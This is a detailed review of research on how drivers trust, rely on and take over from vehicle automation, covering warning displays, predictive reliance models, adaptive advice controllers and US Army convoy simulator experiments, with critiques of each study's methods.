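In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) at Volvo tested what drivers do when they have already seen the danger. On a Swedish test track, 106 people supervised highly reliable automation in a real car that a safety driver controlled from the back seat. In the two relevant experiments, 76 participants followed another car for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. That car then pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary object about three seconds ahead, either a bag of rubbish or an inflatable car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

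Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Participants received a message to look at the road whenever they looked away for too long, and these messages were effective at keeping their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained beforehand, to 60 of the 76 in a classroom, that drivers would have to deal with objects in the lane themselves.

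Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used videos of the same 76 drivers to time when they first showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. Drivers who crashed generally did all four later, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made no difference to how they responded. Pipkorn and colleagues also report that 95% of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act.

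Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards and may have inferred from the crash that they must have trusted the car. The crash rate was similar with the bag of rubbish and the inflatable car, so the crashes probably weren't just a result of drivers reasonably choosing to run over the bag. Some participants may also have assumed that nobody would let them come to harm on a test track, which is harder to rule out.

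A warning that only directed attention to the road would have done little for those 21 drivers, because they were already looking at the object. They needed to know that the car would not avoid it. The doctoral thesis *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) reports that nobody crashed in the same situation when a more highly automated car had issued a takeover request beforehand. The request made clear that the driver was now responsible. It also led drivers to switch the automation off before they met the object, so this result cannot show how well a warning works while the automation is still driving.

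A recent simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found a delay between seeing and acting. Drivers braked or steered later in hands-off Level 2 driving than in manual driving, and with less time left before a collision. The paper discusses one difference in how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but notes that it may have been due to chance.

### Was it the channel or the message?

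A visual display may fail because drivers did not see it or because it gave them no useful information. Many experiments cannot separate these causes because they change both how the warning is delivered and what information it contains. Monsaingeon's multimodal display added sound and vibration, along with an explanation and an instruction. A visual-only version with the same text might have worked as well in the bends, where drivers had 20 seconds to read it.

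The same problem affects *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* (El Jouhri, el Sharkawy and colleagues, 2023), a Delft study in which the visual display appears to perform best. The study tested 45 people aged 18 to 28 in three groups of 15. They played Angry Birds in a simulated Level 3 car on a foggy motorway, and the car prompted them four times to take over because traffic ahead had slowed or stopped. The baseline group heard only a repeated sound. The other two groups also saw coloured light around the cabin and a screen with a brake pedal and the word "Brake". The colour was red for one group and blue for the other.

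| | Sound only | Sound with red display | Sound with blue display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average takeover time | 3.23 s | 2.81 s | 3.08 s |
| Takeovers completed before the car braked by itself | 7.5% | 26% | 11% |
| Rise in trust, on a five-point scale | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Takeover time was the time from the request to the driver's first use of the brake or accelerator. The two groups with displays, taken together, were significantly faster than the baseline group. The overall averages are puzzling, though, because they show a smaller gap than there was at any of the four requests. Drivers with the red display, for instance, were 0.62 to 0.78 seconds faster than the baseline group at each request, but only 0.42 seconds faster in the overall averages.

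Braking was the right response to every request, and only the groups with a display were told to brake. These groups also rated their task as clearer. The coloured light, the screen and the word "Brake" always appeared together, so the gain could have come from any of them. The experiment did test colour separately. People rated red light as far more urgent than blue (3.92 against 2.07 out of 5), but neither takeover times nor trust differed significantly between the two. With 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of colour.

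The bigger problem for all three groups was that, with every interface, the car braked by itself in most takeovers. It did this whenever a collision was less than two seconds away. Yet most participants thought they had handled the situation themselves. Their trust grew after a drive in which the car always stopped in time, so the increase is weak evidence about whether the displays made them safer.

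In *Effects of various in-vehicle human–machine interfaces on drivers’ takeover performance*, Shi, Chai and Cai (2024) combined three display positions (instrument panel, head-up display and the edge of the driver's vision) with two kinds of takeover request, generic and informative. With the peripheral display, drivers took over sooner and spent more time looking at the road and less looking at the request than with the other two displays. Informative requests led to better takeovers than generic ones.

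So a poor result with a generic icon on the instrument panel is weak evidence against visual warnings in general, because a designer could move the icon, make it more specific, or both. Shi and colleagues also found that drivers looked at the mirrors less after an informative request. The request may have already told them what they needed, or they may have stopped checking for themselves, as may have happened with the arrow that Eriksson and colleagues tested.

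The head-up display performed worse than its position would suggest. Shi and colleagues think it risked capturing drivers' attention and producing an "attention tunnel". *Investigating the influence of gaze and context adaptive head up displays* (2022) was motivated by a similar concern that conspicuous head-up graphics can distract drivers from critical parts of the scene during a takeover. A display in the line of sight is easier to notice, but it may draw attention away from the hazard it is supposed to point out. In Pipkorn's thesis, drivers who had been using automation already paid less attention to the road ahead than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request.

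The evidence on sound is more consistent. El Jouhri and colleagues cite earlier work, including a 2021 review by Kim and colleagues, in which drivers responded most slowly to visual-only requests and faster when a sound was added. The Iowa comparison, which used the same bar and message with and without a chime, supports this.

### What a quiet display is good for

Sound has the largest advantage when the driver must respond immediately, but most of what a capability display shows is less urgent. In the earlier example of 1,000 stretches of road, adding a chime to each mild warning would produce about 15 false chimes for every useful one. A bar that dips silently disturbs the driver very little, and a driver who happens to glance at it can use the information.

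The drawback is that some drivers will miss dips in the bar that call for intervention. If only the strong warning had a sound, drivers would still have only the silent bar to alert them on three of the ten stretches that need intervention. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether the driver is supervising the automation or watching a film.

Louder and more urgent signals can also make drivers' responses worse. *Your Interface, Your Control* cites an experiment by Sadeghian Borojeni and colleagues in which drivers on curved roads responded more slowly to urgent cues than to non-urgent ones. Cabin lighting is one gentler way to signal drivers. El Jouhri and colleagues cite research in which it informed people without much mental effort, and a study by Mirnig and colleagues in which it helped Level 3 drivers keep track of which mode the car was in. In Delft, however, the groups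 with coloured displays found the takeover requests more stressful than the group with sound alone.

El Jouhri and colleagues suggest a light that changes colour gradually, with red for the greatest urgency. Participants in their experiment clearly judged red to be more urgent than blue, so colour could show several levels of advice without a number or scale. The researchers did not test a changing light, and it would not work for drivers who cannot tell the colours apart.

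Graded advice can also be audible. Monsaingeon and colleagues contrast their results with those of Seppelt and Lee, whose drivers heard a continuous sound and kept a longer time to collision when traffic braked hard ahead. In Monsaingeon's simulator, the sounds came only once the automation had reached its limit, and they made no difference in traffic jams. A continuous sound can reach a driver who is looking at a phone, which a visual bar cannot, but the driver would have to put up with it for the whole journey.

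## Models that predict reliance and controllers that choose the advice

A display shows the same falling bar to a driver who is already reaching for the wheel and to one who is absorbed in a film. A controller could alert only the driver watching the film. In engineering, a controller is a program or device that repeatedly measures something, acts on it and checks the result, as a thermostat does with room temperature.

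### The control loop

Such a controller would repeat five steps, perhaps once a second:

1. Estimate the driver's state, such as trust, workload or attention, from ratings, glances or use of the controls.
2. Predict whether the driver will keep the automation on or leave it. This is predicted reliance.
3. Estimate which of the two would be better, from the chances of error of the automation and the driver and the cost of switching. This is optimal reliance.
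4. Compare the two, and give advice only if they differ by enough to matter.
5. Observe what the driver does and update the estimates.

Predicted and optimal reliance are easy to confuse because both are about whether the automation is on. A correct prediction that a driver will leave it on through roadworks is no reason to think that the driver should do so.

The fourth step can use the expected-cost rule from earlier:

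value of advice = (rise in the chance of the better choice) × (gain from the better choice) − cost of interrupting

In the earlier roadworks example, taking over gains 90 units after subtracting the penalty for switching. Suppose an interruption subtracts 5 units. A driver absorbed in a film has a 20% chance of taking over unprompted and a 70% chance with advice, so the advice is worth 0.5 × 90 − 5, or 40 units. A watchful driver has a 94% chance of taking over unprompted and a 97% chance with advice. Advising this driver is worth 0.03 × 90 − 5, or about −2 units, so the controller should not advise.

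The calculation requires predicting what the driver would do both with and without advice. Researchers fitted most of the models below to people who received no advice, so these models can predict only what the driver would do without it. US Army researchers have built a controller that runs in real time, but most other work covers one or two of the steps.

### Predicting one driver's reliance

Gao and Lee's model, based on decision field theory, described how plant operators switched between manual and automatic control. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, propose a simpler one that they can fit to a single driver from about eight minutes of driving. It tracks three states, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and updates them every second:

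T(k+1) = a₁T(k) + b₁d(k) + c₁

R(k+1) = a₂R(k) + b₂d(k) + c₂

W(k+1) = a₃W(k) + b₃d(k) + c₃

- T, R and W are trust in the automation, perceived risk and mental workload at second k.
- d is 1 in roadworks and 0 elsewhere.
- a is the share of the old value that carries over, b is the effect of roadworks, and c is a constant push up or down.

These equations are first-order, meaning that each new value depends only on the previous one. The model is called hybrid because it combines these continuous states with reliance, which is either on or off. It predicts that the automation will be on if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. Otherwise, it predicts that the driver will steer by hand. The nine numbers in the equations and the three thresholds differ from driver to driver.

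In an example with invented numbers, a₁ is 0.98, b₁ is −0.01 and c₁ is 0.016, so trust settles at 0.8 on a clear road and falls towards 0.3 in roadworks. The trust threshold is 0.6, and risk and workload give the driver no separate reason to keep the automation on. When the roadworks begin, trust takes 26 seconds to fall below 0.6, and the driver then takes over. If the roadworks last five minutes, trust takes 46 seconds after they end to climb back above the threshold.

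If the human drives better in the roadworks and the automation drives better everywhere else, optimal reliance changes as soon as the roadworks begin and again as soon as they end. Predicted reliance changes 26 seconds after the start and 46 seconds after the end. A controller would therefore have a reason to recommend taking over during the first delay and using the automation during the second. Between these two periods, the model predicts that the driver will already be driving manually, so no advice is needed.

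To fit the model, Jeevanandam and Jain had 16 people aged 19 to 31, 12 of them women, drive a simulated Level 3 car through a city. Construction zones forced the car to merge left. Drivers could switch the automation on and off as they liked. The simulation paused at red lights and stop signs while they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident.

The automation never made an error, but the researchers did not tell participants this. Drivers therefore had little to gain from taking over, and optimal reliance hardly changed during the drive. The experiment can test predictions of what drivers do, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a controller could detect when drivers are wrong.

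When Jeevanandam and Jain fitted the model to each person's whole drive, its output matched the actual mode (automation on or off) for more than 80% of the time in 13 of the 16 cases. In three of these 13, no state crossed a threshold, so the model predicted the same mode from start to finish. It scored 100% in two of those three because the drivers never switched modes. A model can score well on second-by-second accuracy by being right during the long stretches when nothing changes, but a controller needs to predict the changes correctly.

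The model also closely matched the ratings given by seven drivers. Jeevanandam and Jain refitted it to the first half of each of these drivers' drives and used it to predict the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four drivers, 67% for a fifth, and 41% and 36% for the other two, which is worse than tossing a coin. In one of the better cases, the model predicted all three of a driver's later takeovers from about five minutes of driving and seven sets of ratings.

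One weakness may be that each state has a single threshold for both leaving the automation and returning to it. A driver whose trust hovered around that value would keep switching back and forth. Gao and Lee's model avoids this by using two thresholds with a gap between them.

### Two drivers with different thresholds

Jeevanandam and Jain illustrate the use of thresholds with two imaginary drivers whose trust changes in similar ways. Driver X has trust of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, while Driver Y has trust of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4. Both are using the automation, but X's trust is 0.6 above the level at which X would stop using it, and Y's is only 0.1 above.

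With the invented numbers used above, both drivers' trust falls towards 0.3 in roadworks. Driver Y takes over after 35 seconds. Driver X's trust never drops below 0.3, so X stays with the automation however long the roadworks last. Jeevanandam and Jain conclude that if the car predicts it will need help, X should get the takeover request earlier, because drivers who trust automation too much tend to take over badly.

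This makes sense if the automation needs help. If it can handle the roadworks, X is right to leave it on, and Y is the driver who could benefit from advice. The distance from a threshold predicts which driver will keep using the automation, but a controller needs separate information to judge whether doing so is a mistake.

Jeevanandam and Jain did not test takeover requests or any other advice. Their general equations allow an input that the car controls, such as how much it explains, but they fitted the model with roadworks as the only input and plan to add car-controlled inputs later.

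### Sorting drivers into two groups

A car has no data on a new owner, and repeatedly asking for trust ratings would soon annoy the driver. A compromise is to sort drivers into a few types and fit one model to each. Liu, Akash and colleagues (2021) tried this in *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*, using people who watched recordings of a simulated Level 2 car online. The car drove through ten intersections. At some it began braking smoothly more than 60 metres before the stop line, and at others it braked hard within the last 25. Viewers pressed the space bar if they would have wanted to take over, and rated their trust after each intersection.

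The researchers analysed 138 people who had seen at least one late stop followed by more intersections. They described each person by 12 features, including initial trust, how fast trust fell after a late stop and how fast it recovered. A clustering algorithm then divided them into 102 "confident" and 36 "skeptical" viewers. Skeptical viewers began with less trust and lost it faster.

Separate models for the two groups reduced the squared error in predicted trust by 31% compared with a single model for everyone. Grouping people by age, gender or driving style helped far less, and in some cases made predictions worse. Liu and colleagues measured takeover predictions with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed takeovers and predicted takeovers that didn't happen. The score was 0.42 for the general model, 0.47 for the confident group's model and 0.65 for the skeptical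 group's model.

Part of this gain comes from the method. The researchers grouped people by their trust ratings from the entire drive, including the ratings the models then had to predict. Grouping people with similar ratings makes those ratings easier to predict almost by definition. The fair test would be to assign new drivers to groups using ratings from their first few minutes, then predict the rest. Liu and colleagues suggest that a small amount of data would be enough to place a new user, but they did not test this.

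The takeover score is still low for the confident group, so a controller would predict takeovers least accurately for these viewers. They made up three-quarters of the sample, and confident drivers are presumably most at risk of over-reliance, which makes accurate prediction most important for them.

### Estimating who would drive better

Optimal reliance depends on the driver's ability as well as the car's. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, propose putting both on the same scale. The driver involvement deficit is the share of a driver's mental and physical resources that is unavailable for driving, from 0 for someone fully fit to 1 for someone unable to contribute. The vehicle engagement deficit is the same for the automation. They combine the two as follows:

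cumulative deficit = driver's deficit + vehicle's deficit − 1

The result is negative when the driver and car together have more than enough resources for the task, and positive when they have too few. Suppose a tired driver has a deficit of 0.6. On a clear road, where the car's deficit is 0.3, the result is −0.1. If roadworks raise the car's deficit to 0.5, the result is +0.1, and the car should reduce the risk in some other way, for example by making a safety stop.

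A controller that can only recommend one of two drivers has no good advice when both are dangerous. The expected-cost rule has the same problem, because it still picks whichever driver has the lower expected cost. Adding a third recommendation, such as slowing down or stopping, would be sensible.

The formula assumes that the driver and the car cooperate perfectly and that the complexity of the surroundings stays constant. Halin and colleagues say that how to measure this complexity is an open question, and the framework has not yet been implemented in a working system. The car would also manage risk by switching its own features on and off, rather than by advising the driver.

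Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, estimated the human driver's behavior from data. They trained a simulated driver by trial and error, then gave it human limits, so that it misjudges distances, reacts strongly to things that approach fast, and acts after a delay. During a real driver's takeover, the program tests 20 combinations of these limits against the last half-second of driving, gives more weight to those that reproduce it best, and simulates the next three seconds.

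The data came from 41 people aged 20 to 35 in a simulator built around a production car. Each made 32 takeovers at 100 km/h, with roadworks blocking their lane and four to ten seconds' warning. About 350 of the 1,312 takeovers ended in a collision, so the task was much harder than in most of the experiments described earlier.

Sun and colleagues tested the program on 200 of the collisions. It predicted 89.5% of them at least half a second ahead and 58.5% at least two seconds ahead. The simulated driver without human limits predicted 41.5% and 0%, and a simple projection of each vehicle's current speed and direction predicted 22% and 15%.

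These figures do not measure false alarms, because the test included no safe takeovers. A program that predicted a collision every time would have scored 100%. The comparison with the simpler methods is still informative, but some of the advantage over them could come from predicting collisions more often in general.

Sun and colleagues also used eye tracking to check whether the estimated limits were real. When the program inferred that a driver was judging distances badly, the eye tracker usually recorded unusual gaze at about the same time. But many of these matches would have occurred by chance, because any overlap counted as a match and the definition of unusual gaze was broad. One of its several criteria alone covered 35% of the recording.

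The bigger difficulty for a controller that advises who should drive is that the program assesses drivers from how they steer and brake, so its estimate is available only after they have taken over. The controller therefore can't use it to predict whether someone watching a film would drive well. The estimate could help determine whether the car should assist a driver who is already struggling, as Sun and colleagues propose, but they have not tested such assistance.

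### Changing how much the automation explains

A controller can also keep the recommendation the same and change the explanation that comes with it. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built one with a partially observable Markov decision process, a way of planning when something important is hidden and has to be inferred from what people do. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the latest action.

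They tested it on a simulated search of buildings, not on driving. A robot checked each building for gunmen and recommended light or heavy armour, and an online participant chose which to wear. Half the buildings contained gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. The model had these parts:

- States: the participant's trust is low or high, and so is the workload. The controller cannot see either.
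- Actions: the robot's recommendation, whether its previous one was right, and how much it explains. The controller can choose only the explanation, which is a bare report, a report with a bar for the level of danger, or both of these with seven thermal images.
- Observations: whether the participant follows the recommendation, and how long the decision takes.
- Reward: the time lost in each building, counted as a penalty, combined with a penalty for slow decisions.

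Akash and colleagues fitted the model to 196 people who had seen each explanation level for a whole mission of 15 buildings. In the fitted model, people with high trust follow the robot 97.9% of the time, and people with low trust reject its advice 99.7% of the time. The hidden trust state is therefore almost the same as compliance. A single refusal by a new participant would lower the estimated chance of high trust from 87% to about 13%. People also refuse advice for other reasons, such as a gunman in the thermal images, and this model would record that as a loss of trust.

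The penalties also have a surprising consequence:

| | No gunmen | Gunmen |
|---|---|---|
| Light armour | 3 s | 23 s |
| Heavy armour | 7 s | 7 s |

If the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen. Following the advice takes 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23 = 9 seconds on average, while wearing heavy armour takes 7. Without information beyond the robot's report, the best policy is to wear heavy armour every time, even when the robot recommends light. So the controller tries to raise trust when the robot recommends heavy armour, and offers more explanation when it recommends light armour and trust seems too high. It distinguishes the compliance it predicts from the compliance that is optimal, and sometimes tries to make people comply less.

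Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the controller, which differed in how much weight they gave to good decisions over fast ones, on another 197 people. Among the fixed explanation levels, full explanations led to the best decisions, while the two lower levels led to faster ones. All three controllers fell between the extremes on both decision quality and speed. The version with the middle weighting produced better but slower decisions than a fixed medium explanation.

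This shows that a designer can use the controller to trade speed for accuracy, but not that adapting to the person helps, because a controller that mixed the three levels at random would probably also have produced intermediate results. Akash and colleagues add that they fitted the model to people whose explanations stayed the same for a whole mission, whereas the controllers sometimes changed the explanations from one building to the next.

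Akash, Jain and Misu applied the same kind of model to driving in *Toward Adaptive Trust Calibration for Level 2 Driving Automation* (2020), again with trust and workload as hidden states. According to Jeevanandam and Jain, the paper showed that trust stays fairly steady when the automation is highly reliable, which agrees with their own finding that most of a driver's trust carries over from one second to the next. If so, ordinary driving with good automation gives a controller little information. A driver's reactions to failures would provide more, but failures should be rare.

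### Choosing a route to build trust

Cars can also influence reliance through what drivers encounter and in what order. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021), in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, used a partially observable Markov decision process to choose routes. They asked 100 people online to watch videos of an automated car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. After each, viewers decided whether to take over and answered questions about trust. The planner then used this formula for the chance that a driver leaves the automation on:

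chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−v), where v = b × (reward for success) + (1 − b) × (reward for failure)

Here b is the driver's belief that the automation will cope, which rises with trust. For a pedestrian, the researchers set the reward for success at 3 and for failure at −9. A driver who is 90% sure that the automation will cope has an 86% chance of leaving it on, while a driver who is 70% sure has a 35% chance.

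For an oncoming truck, the model's rewards are 1 and 0, so even complete certainty gives only a 73% chance that a driver doesn't take over. The model therefore predicts that at least 27% of drivers take over, but none of the 22 drivers did in the simulator study that followed.

The planner produced one route that accounted for changing trust and another that did not. The trust-based route had a truck, an empty stretch, an obstacle and a pedestrian, in that order. The other had the same kinds of event in reverse order. Eleven drivers took each route in a moving simulator, and the car announced each event with a sound and a message.

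Drivers on the trust-based route took over less often and scored significantly higher on the planner's reward. They also reported more trust and gave more positive answers in a survey afterwards. On the other route, average trust fell sharply at the first event, the pedestrian, then recovered slowly.

The reward gave 1 to 3 points for each event that the automation handled, 5 for an empty stretch and none for manual driving. The automation handled every event safely, so the score measures only how seldom drivers took over, weighted by event. The result shows that people rely on automation more if it starts with something easy. More reliance was an improvement in this simulator because the automation never failed. With automation that sometimes hits obstacles, the same route could lead drivers to rely on it too much by the time they reach the hardest event, at the end.

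Sheng and colleagues gave no advice about who should drive, and they compared only the two routes. Each group experienced a single sequence of events, so the order of events could explain the whole difference. If so, a designer could get the same benefit from a simple rule, such as starting with the easier roads, without estimating anyone's trust.

### A spoken adviser built on nine Tesla drivers

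*Adaptive Driving Assistant Model (ADAM) for Advising Drivers of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes a design closer to a complete adviser. It would combine data on speed, distraction, road conditions and the driver's trust, and then either say nothing or tell the driver to speed up, slow down, brake or stop. The paper reports 80% accuracy in predicting trust and 90% to 95% accuracy in choosing advice. Both figures come mostly from generated data, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem.

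In the summer of 2021, nine men aged 18 to 22 with no experience of Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, each drove a Model X around the same loop three times: once by hand, once with Autopilot and once in whichever mode they preferred. Six of them provided usable data, with two Autopilot laps each. The researchers calculated 24 measures of each lap and picked the three that correlated best with ratings of how reliable the car was: average speed downhill, variation in lane position in turns, and variation in speed on curves. With 24 measures and only 12 laps, some strong correlations would appear by chance.

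Neither of the two measures they tried first, time spent on Autopilot and the number of times the driver braked, correlated strongly with trust. The sample is tiny, but this is another reason not to infer trust directly from reliance.

Twelve laps are too few to train the models, so the researchers fitted a statistical distribution to each measure and to the trust ratings, then generated up to 1,000 artificial laps from these distributions. If they drew each value separately, the artificial laps contained no link between driving and trust for a model to learn. The models' accuracy, defined as 100% minus the average percentage error, is consistent with this. The two better models scored between 76% and 80%. The generated ratings centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.95, so a program that ignored the driving data and always predicted 4 would score about 78%.

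The 90% to 95% accuracy is for the second stage, which chooses the advice. Each of the four inputs has three levels, which gives 81 combinations. The researchers assigned points to each level, added up the points for each combination and divided the totals into five bands, one for each kind of advice. A program could apply this rule with a table of 81 rows. The researchers trained models to reproduce the bands and tested them on cases generated from US statistics on speeding, distraction and weather-related crashes and from surveys, including one of Tesla owners. The accuracy is therefore how often the models' output matched the researchers' own scoring rule.

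Agreement with the rule would be valuable if the rule gave good advice. With one of the paper's weightings, a slightly distracted driver travelling at a normal speed on a poor road falls in the second-lowest band. If the bands follow the order in which the paper lists the advice, this driver would be advised to speed up.

No driver heard the advice, and none of it concerned whether the human or Autopilot should drive. A real test would have to compare the spoken advice with what a good driver or instructor would have recommended, and then observe how drivers responded to it.

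### When the controller is wrong or silent

A controller usually has to rely on the automation's estimate of its own chance of error. Suppose the true chance in the roadworks is 20%, but the software estimates 0.1%, as on a clear road. The controller would then favor keeping the automation on. A driver who was already going to leave it on would get no advice and be no worse off than without a controller. But a driver who has noticed the yellow lines and is about to take over would get advice to let the car drive, which can reverse a correct decision. The driver would be most likely to follow this advice if the controller's earlier advice had been good.

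Jeevanandam and Jain, and Sheng and colleagues, avoided this problem by using automation that never failed. That is reasonable for a first study of how people behave, but it means the controller did not have to do its hardest task.

Silence is a problem even with accurate estimates, because drivers can't tell why a controller that follows the loop is silent. The automation may be performing well, or it may be performing poorly while the controller predicts that the driver will take over without advice. After a few weeks of good advice, a driver may start to treat silence as a sign that all is well, as drivers in He and colleagues' study did when they waited for a takeover request. The driver then waits to be told to take over, so a prediction that was correct before the driver had an adviser becomes wrong.

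Refitting the model to drivers who have had the adviser for a while would correct some of this. Their behaviour may change again when the controller changes, so researchers would have to repeat the process and check that it settles. A simpler remedy is to combine the controller with a capability display that stays visible, so that the driver could see a low bar even when the controller gives no advice.

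The people behind these models also limit what a controller can assume about other drivers.

| Work | People tested | What the accuracy or benefit refers to | What people received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeevanandam and Jain | 16 in a simulator | Whether the automation was on, second by second | No advice |
| Liu and colleagues | 138 watching videos | Trust ratings and wishes to take over | No advice |
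| Sun and colleagues | 41 in a simulator | Collisions after a takeover had begun | Takeover requests, but no help from the model |
| Akash and colleagues | 197 searching simulated buildings | Time lost and speed of decisions | Explanations chosen by the controller |
| Sheng and colleagues | 22 in a simulator | The planner's own reward | A route chosen by the planner |
| ADAM | 9 in a Tesla | Generated trust ratings and a scoring rule | No advice |

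Nearly all the participants who sat behind a wheel were in their late teens, twenties or early thirties. Older drivers may respond more slowly or have firmer habits, in which case thresholds fitted to students would be wrong for them. Fitting a model to each driver would solve this in principle, but Jeevanandam and Jain's results on unseen data show that such models are still unreliable when fitted to only a few minutes of driving.

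More data would make predictions more accurate but might not help drivers. If a driver keeps the automation on for 95% of a journey and should have taken over during half of that time, a model that always predicts "on" is 95% accurate but never identifies a moment for advice. A model that is right only 80% of the time would be more useful for choosing advice if it identified most of the stretches where the driver is about to make a serious mistake.

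To measure the benefit, researchers would have to randomly assign drivers to the controller's advice, a simpler rule such as advising everyone whenever the automation's estimate falls below a cutoff, or no advice. They would then compare the groups' time spent in over-reliance and under-reliance and their number of dangerous moments. The comparison with the simple rule matters most, because it would show whether predicting the driver's behaviour adds anything to knowing how well the automation is performing.

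## The US Army experiments on when drivers switch automation on and off

The US Army wants vehicles that can partly drive themselves, including in convoys, and needs soldiers to use the automation at the right times. Its researchers first recorded when drivers switched automation on and off without advice. They then built a controller to influence those choices as drivers made them.

### From measuring trust to predicting a decision

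In *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Army and Navy researchers, Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016) argued that the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour. They concluded that measuring a driver's trust from moment to moment and correcting it whenever it was too high or too low would not work well. In earlier experiments, some people had reported high trust and then chosen manual control, while others had reported low trust and used poor automation anyway, particularly when they had a lot else to do. Even if a car could measure trust perfectly, it would still have to predict what the driver was about to do.

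Researchers could already predict some behaviour from the automation's record of errors. People rely less on automation that often misses problems, and comply less with automation that gives many false alarms. But these patterns are averages over many people, so a car can't use them to predict whether a particular driver will switch the automation on or off in the next few seconds. Once the driver has switched it, the car can no longer prevent a mistaken choice.

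Drnec and colleagues therefore proposed predicting the "interaction decision", the choice that comes just before a driver uses or overrides the automation. In their account, a person notices a decision to make, puts a value on each option, and compares the values until the difference reaches a threshold. This resembles Gao and Lee's model, but Drnec and colleagues hoped to detect the process as it happened, from changes in the driver's body. For example, an alert or a sudden change on the road tends to raise skin conductance and make the heartbeat less variable.

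Detecting a decision early enough is difficult. Electrodes on the scalp pick up signs of a decision only a few hundred milliseconds beforehand, and Drnec and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their use. Brain scanners have detected signs up to seven seconds beforehand, but the people in those experiments were lying still and making choices with nothing at stake, such as whether to press a left or right button.

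Half a second is far too short for a driver to read or hear advice, since even three seconds seemed too short in Monsaingeon and colleagues' experiment. To leave time for advice, a predictor needs evidence that is available earlier, such as the road ahead and the driver's past behavior.

### A driving task with a score

*Analysis of Facial Expressions* (Neubauer, Gremillion and colleagues, 2020) describes the first experiment. Drivers sat in a three-screen simulator on a moving platform and followed another vehicle around a two-lane circuit. They also pressed buttons to classify pedestrians. The lead vehicle changed speed, gusts of wind pushed the car sideways, and some pedestrians walked into the road.

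Each person made five drives of about 12 minutes. The first was manual. In the other four, drivers had automation that controlled either speed alone (Level 1) or both speed and steering. The researchers called the second type full automation, though it is only Level 2. Each type had a reliable and an unreliable version. The unreliable versions kept distance and lane position less steadily and could be slow to recover after a disturbance. Drivers knew which type they had but not how reliable it was, and they could switch it on or off whenever they liked.

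They could also see a running score, which affected their pay:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Start of the drive | 500 |
| Completing the circuit, in nine instalments | +100 |
| Leaving the lane or the correct following distance | −2 |
| Wrong or missed button press for a pedestrian | −5 |
| Collision with a vehicle | −50 |
| Collision with a pedestrian | −100 |

The score is the testbed's best feature for studying advice. It assigns a penalty to each error, as the expected-cost rule requires, whether the human or the automation is driving. The sizes of the penalties are hard to defend outside the simulator, since hitting a pedestrian carries the same penalty as 50 lane or distance errors. A controller that maximised this score could put pedestrians in more danger than would be acceptable on a real road.

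The score also gave drivers more feedback than they would have in an ordinary car. Drivers who saw their points drop while the automation was on could tell that something was wrong, even without a capability display. They also had to watch for pedestrians, which gave them a reason to keep looking at the road. The experiment therefore tests how people judge automation they are watching, rather than how to regain the attention of drivers who are absorbed in something else, such as a film.

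### How use followed reliability

In 2022, researchers at Arizona State University reanalysed the drives of 16 participants. They calculated the running reliance fraction, the share of the drive so far spent with the automation on. The table gives its average at the end of each drive, with separate figures for the three highest and two lowest scorers.

| Automation | All 16 drivers | Three high scorers | Two low scorers |
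|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, speed only | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Reliable, full | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Unreliable, speed only | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Unreliable, full | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.55 |

On average, drivers used reliable speed-only automation for a little over nine minutes of a 12-minute drive and unreliable full automation for just under four, though nobody had told them which was reliable. Drivers can evidently adjust their reliance a great deal without advice, at least when the automation's quality stays the same throughout a drive and its errors are frequent and visible.

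Drivers also adjusted quickly. The researchers tracked the fraction of time since the start that drivers had used the automation. This fraction was slightly higher for the unreliable versions until about 50 seconds in, and lower after that. The researchers concluded that people needed about 50 seconds to notice how good the automation was. Drivers probably needed less time, because the fraction includes all earlier use and so responds late to a change. At about 50 seconds, they had used both versions for the same total time. Since they had used the unreliable versions more at first, they must have begun to favour the reliable ones before then.

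An owner would probably take much longer to learn the same thing, because errors are much rarer in a production car than on the Army circuit. The roadworks problem also differs because the automation gets worse partway through a journey, which makes what the driver has learned so far misleading. No drive in the Army experiment included a planned change in reliability, so it can't show how fast drivers notice one.

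*Analysis of trust in autonomy for convoy operations* (Gremillion, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2016), the first analysis of the experiment, found that people used poor automation less as a drive went on and that features of the course strongly influenced when drivers used the automation. These features are useful to a controller because a map can show a bend well before the driver reaches it, while a scalp electrode gives less than a second's notice. The paper also used them to estimate the momentary risk and how well the human and the automation would each perform. Such estimates could fill in the four cells of appropriate and inappropriate reliance.

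### Did drivers need any help?

Average scores are more informative on this question than the reliance figures. From about 200 seconds to the end of the drive, scores were highest with reliable speed-only automation, followed by unreliable speed-only automation, reliable full automation, manual driving and unreliable full automation.

Drivers with unreliable full automation could have switched it off at once and driven by hand, but on average they did worse than they had without any automation. This happened even though the manual drive was at a disadvantage, since it served as practice and did not count towards their pay. The result is the clearest sign in the data that some drivers used the automation at the wrong times, although the ranking comes from the averages of only 16 people and was not tested for significance.

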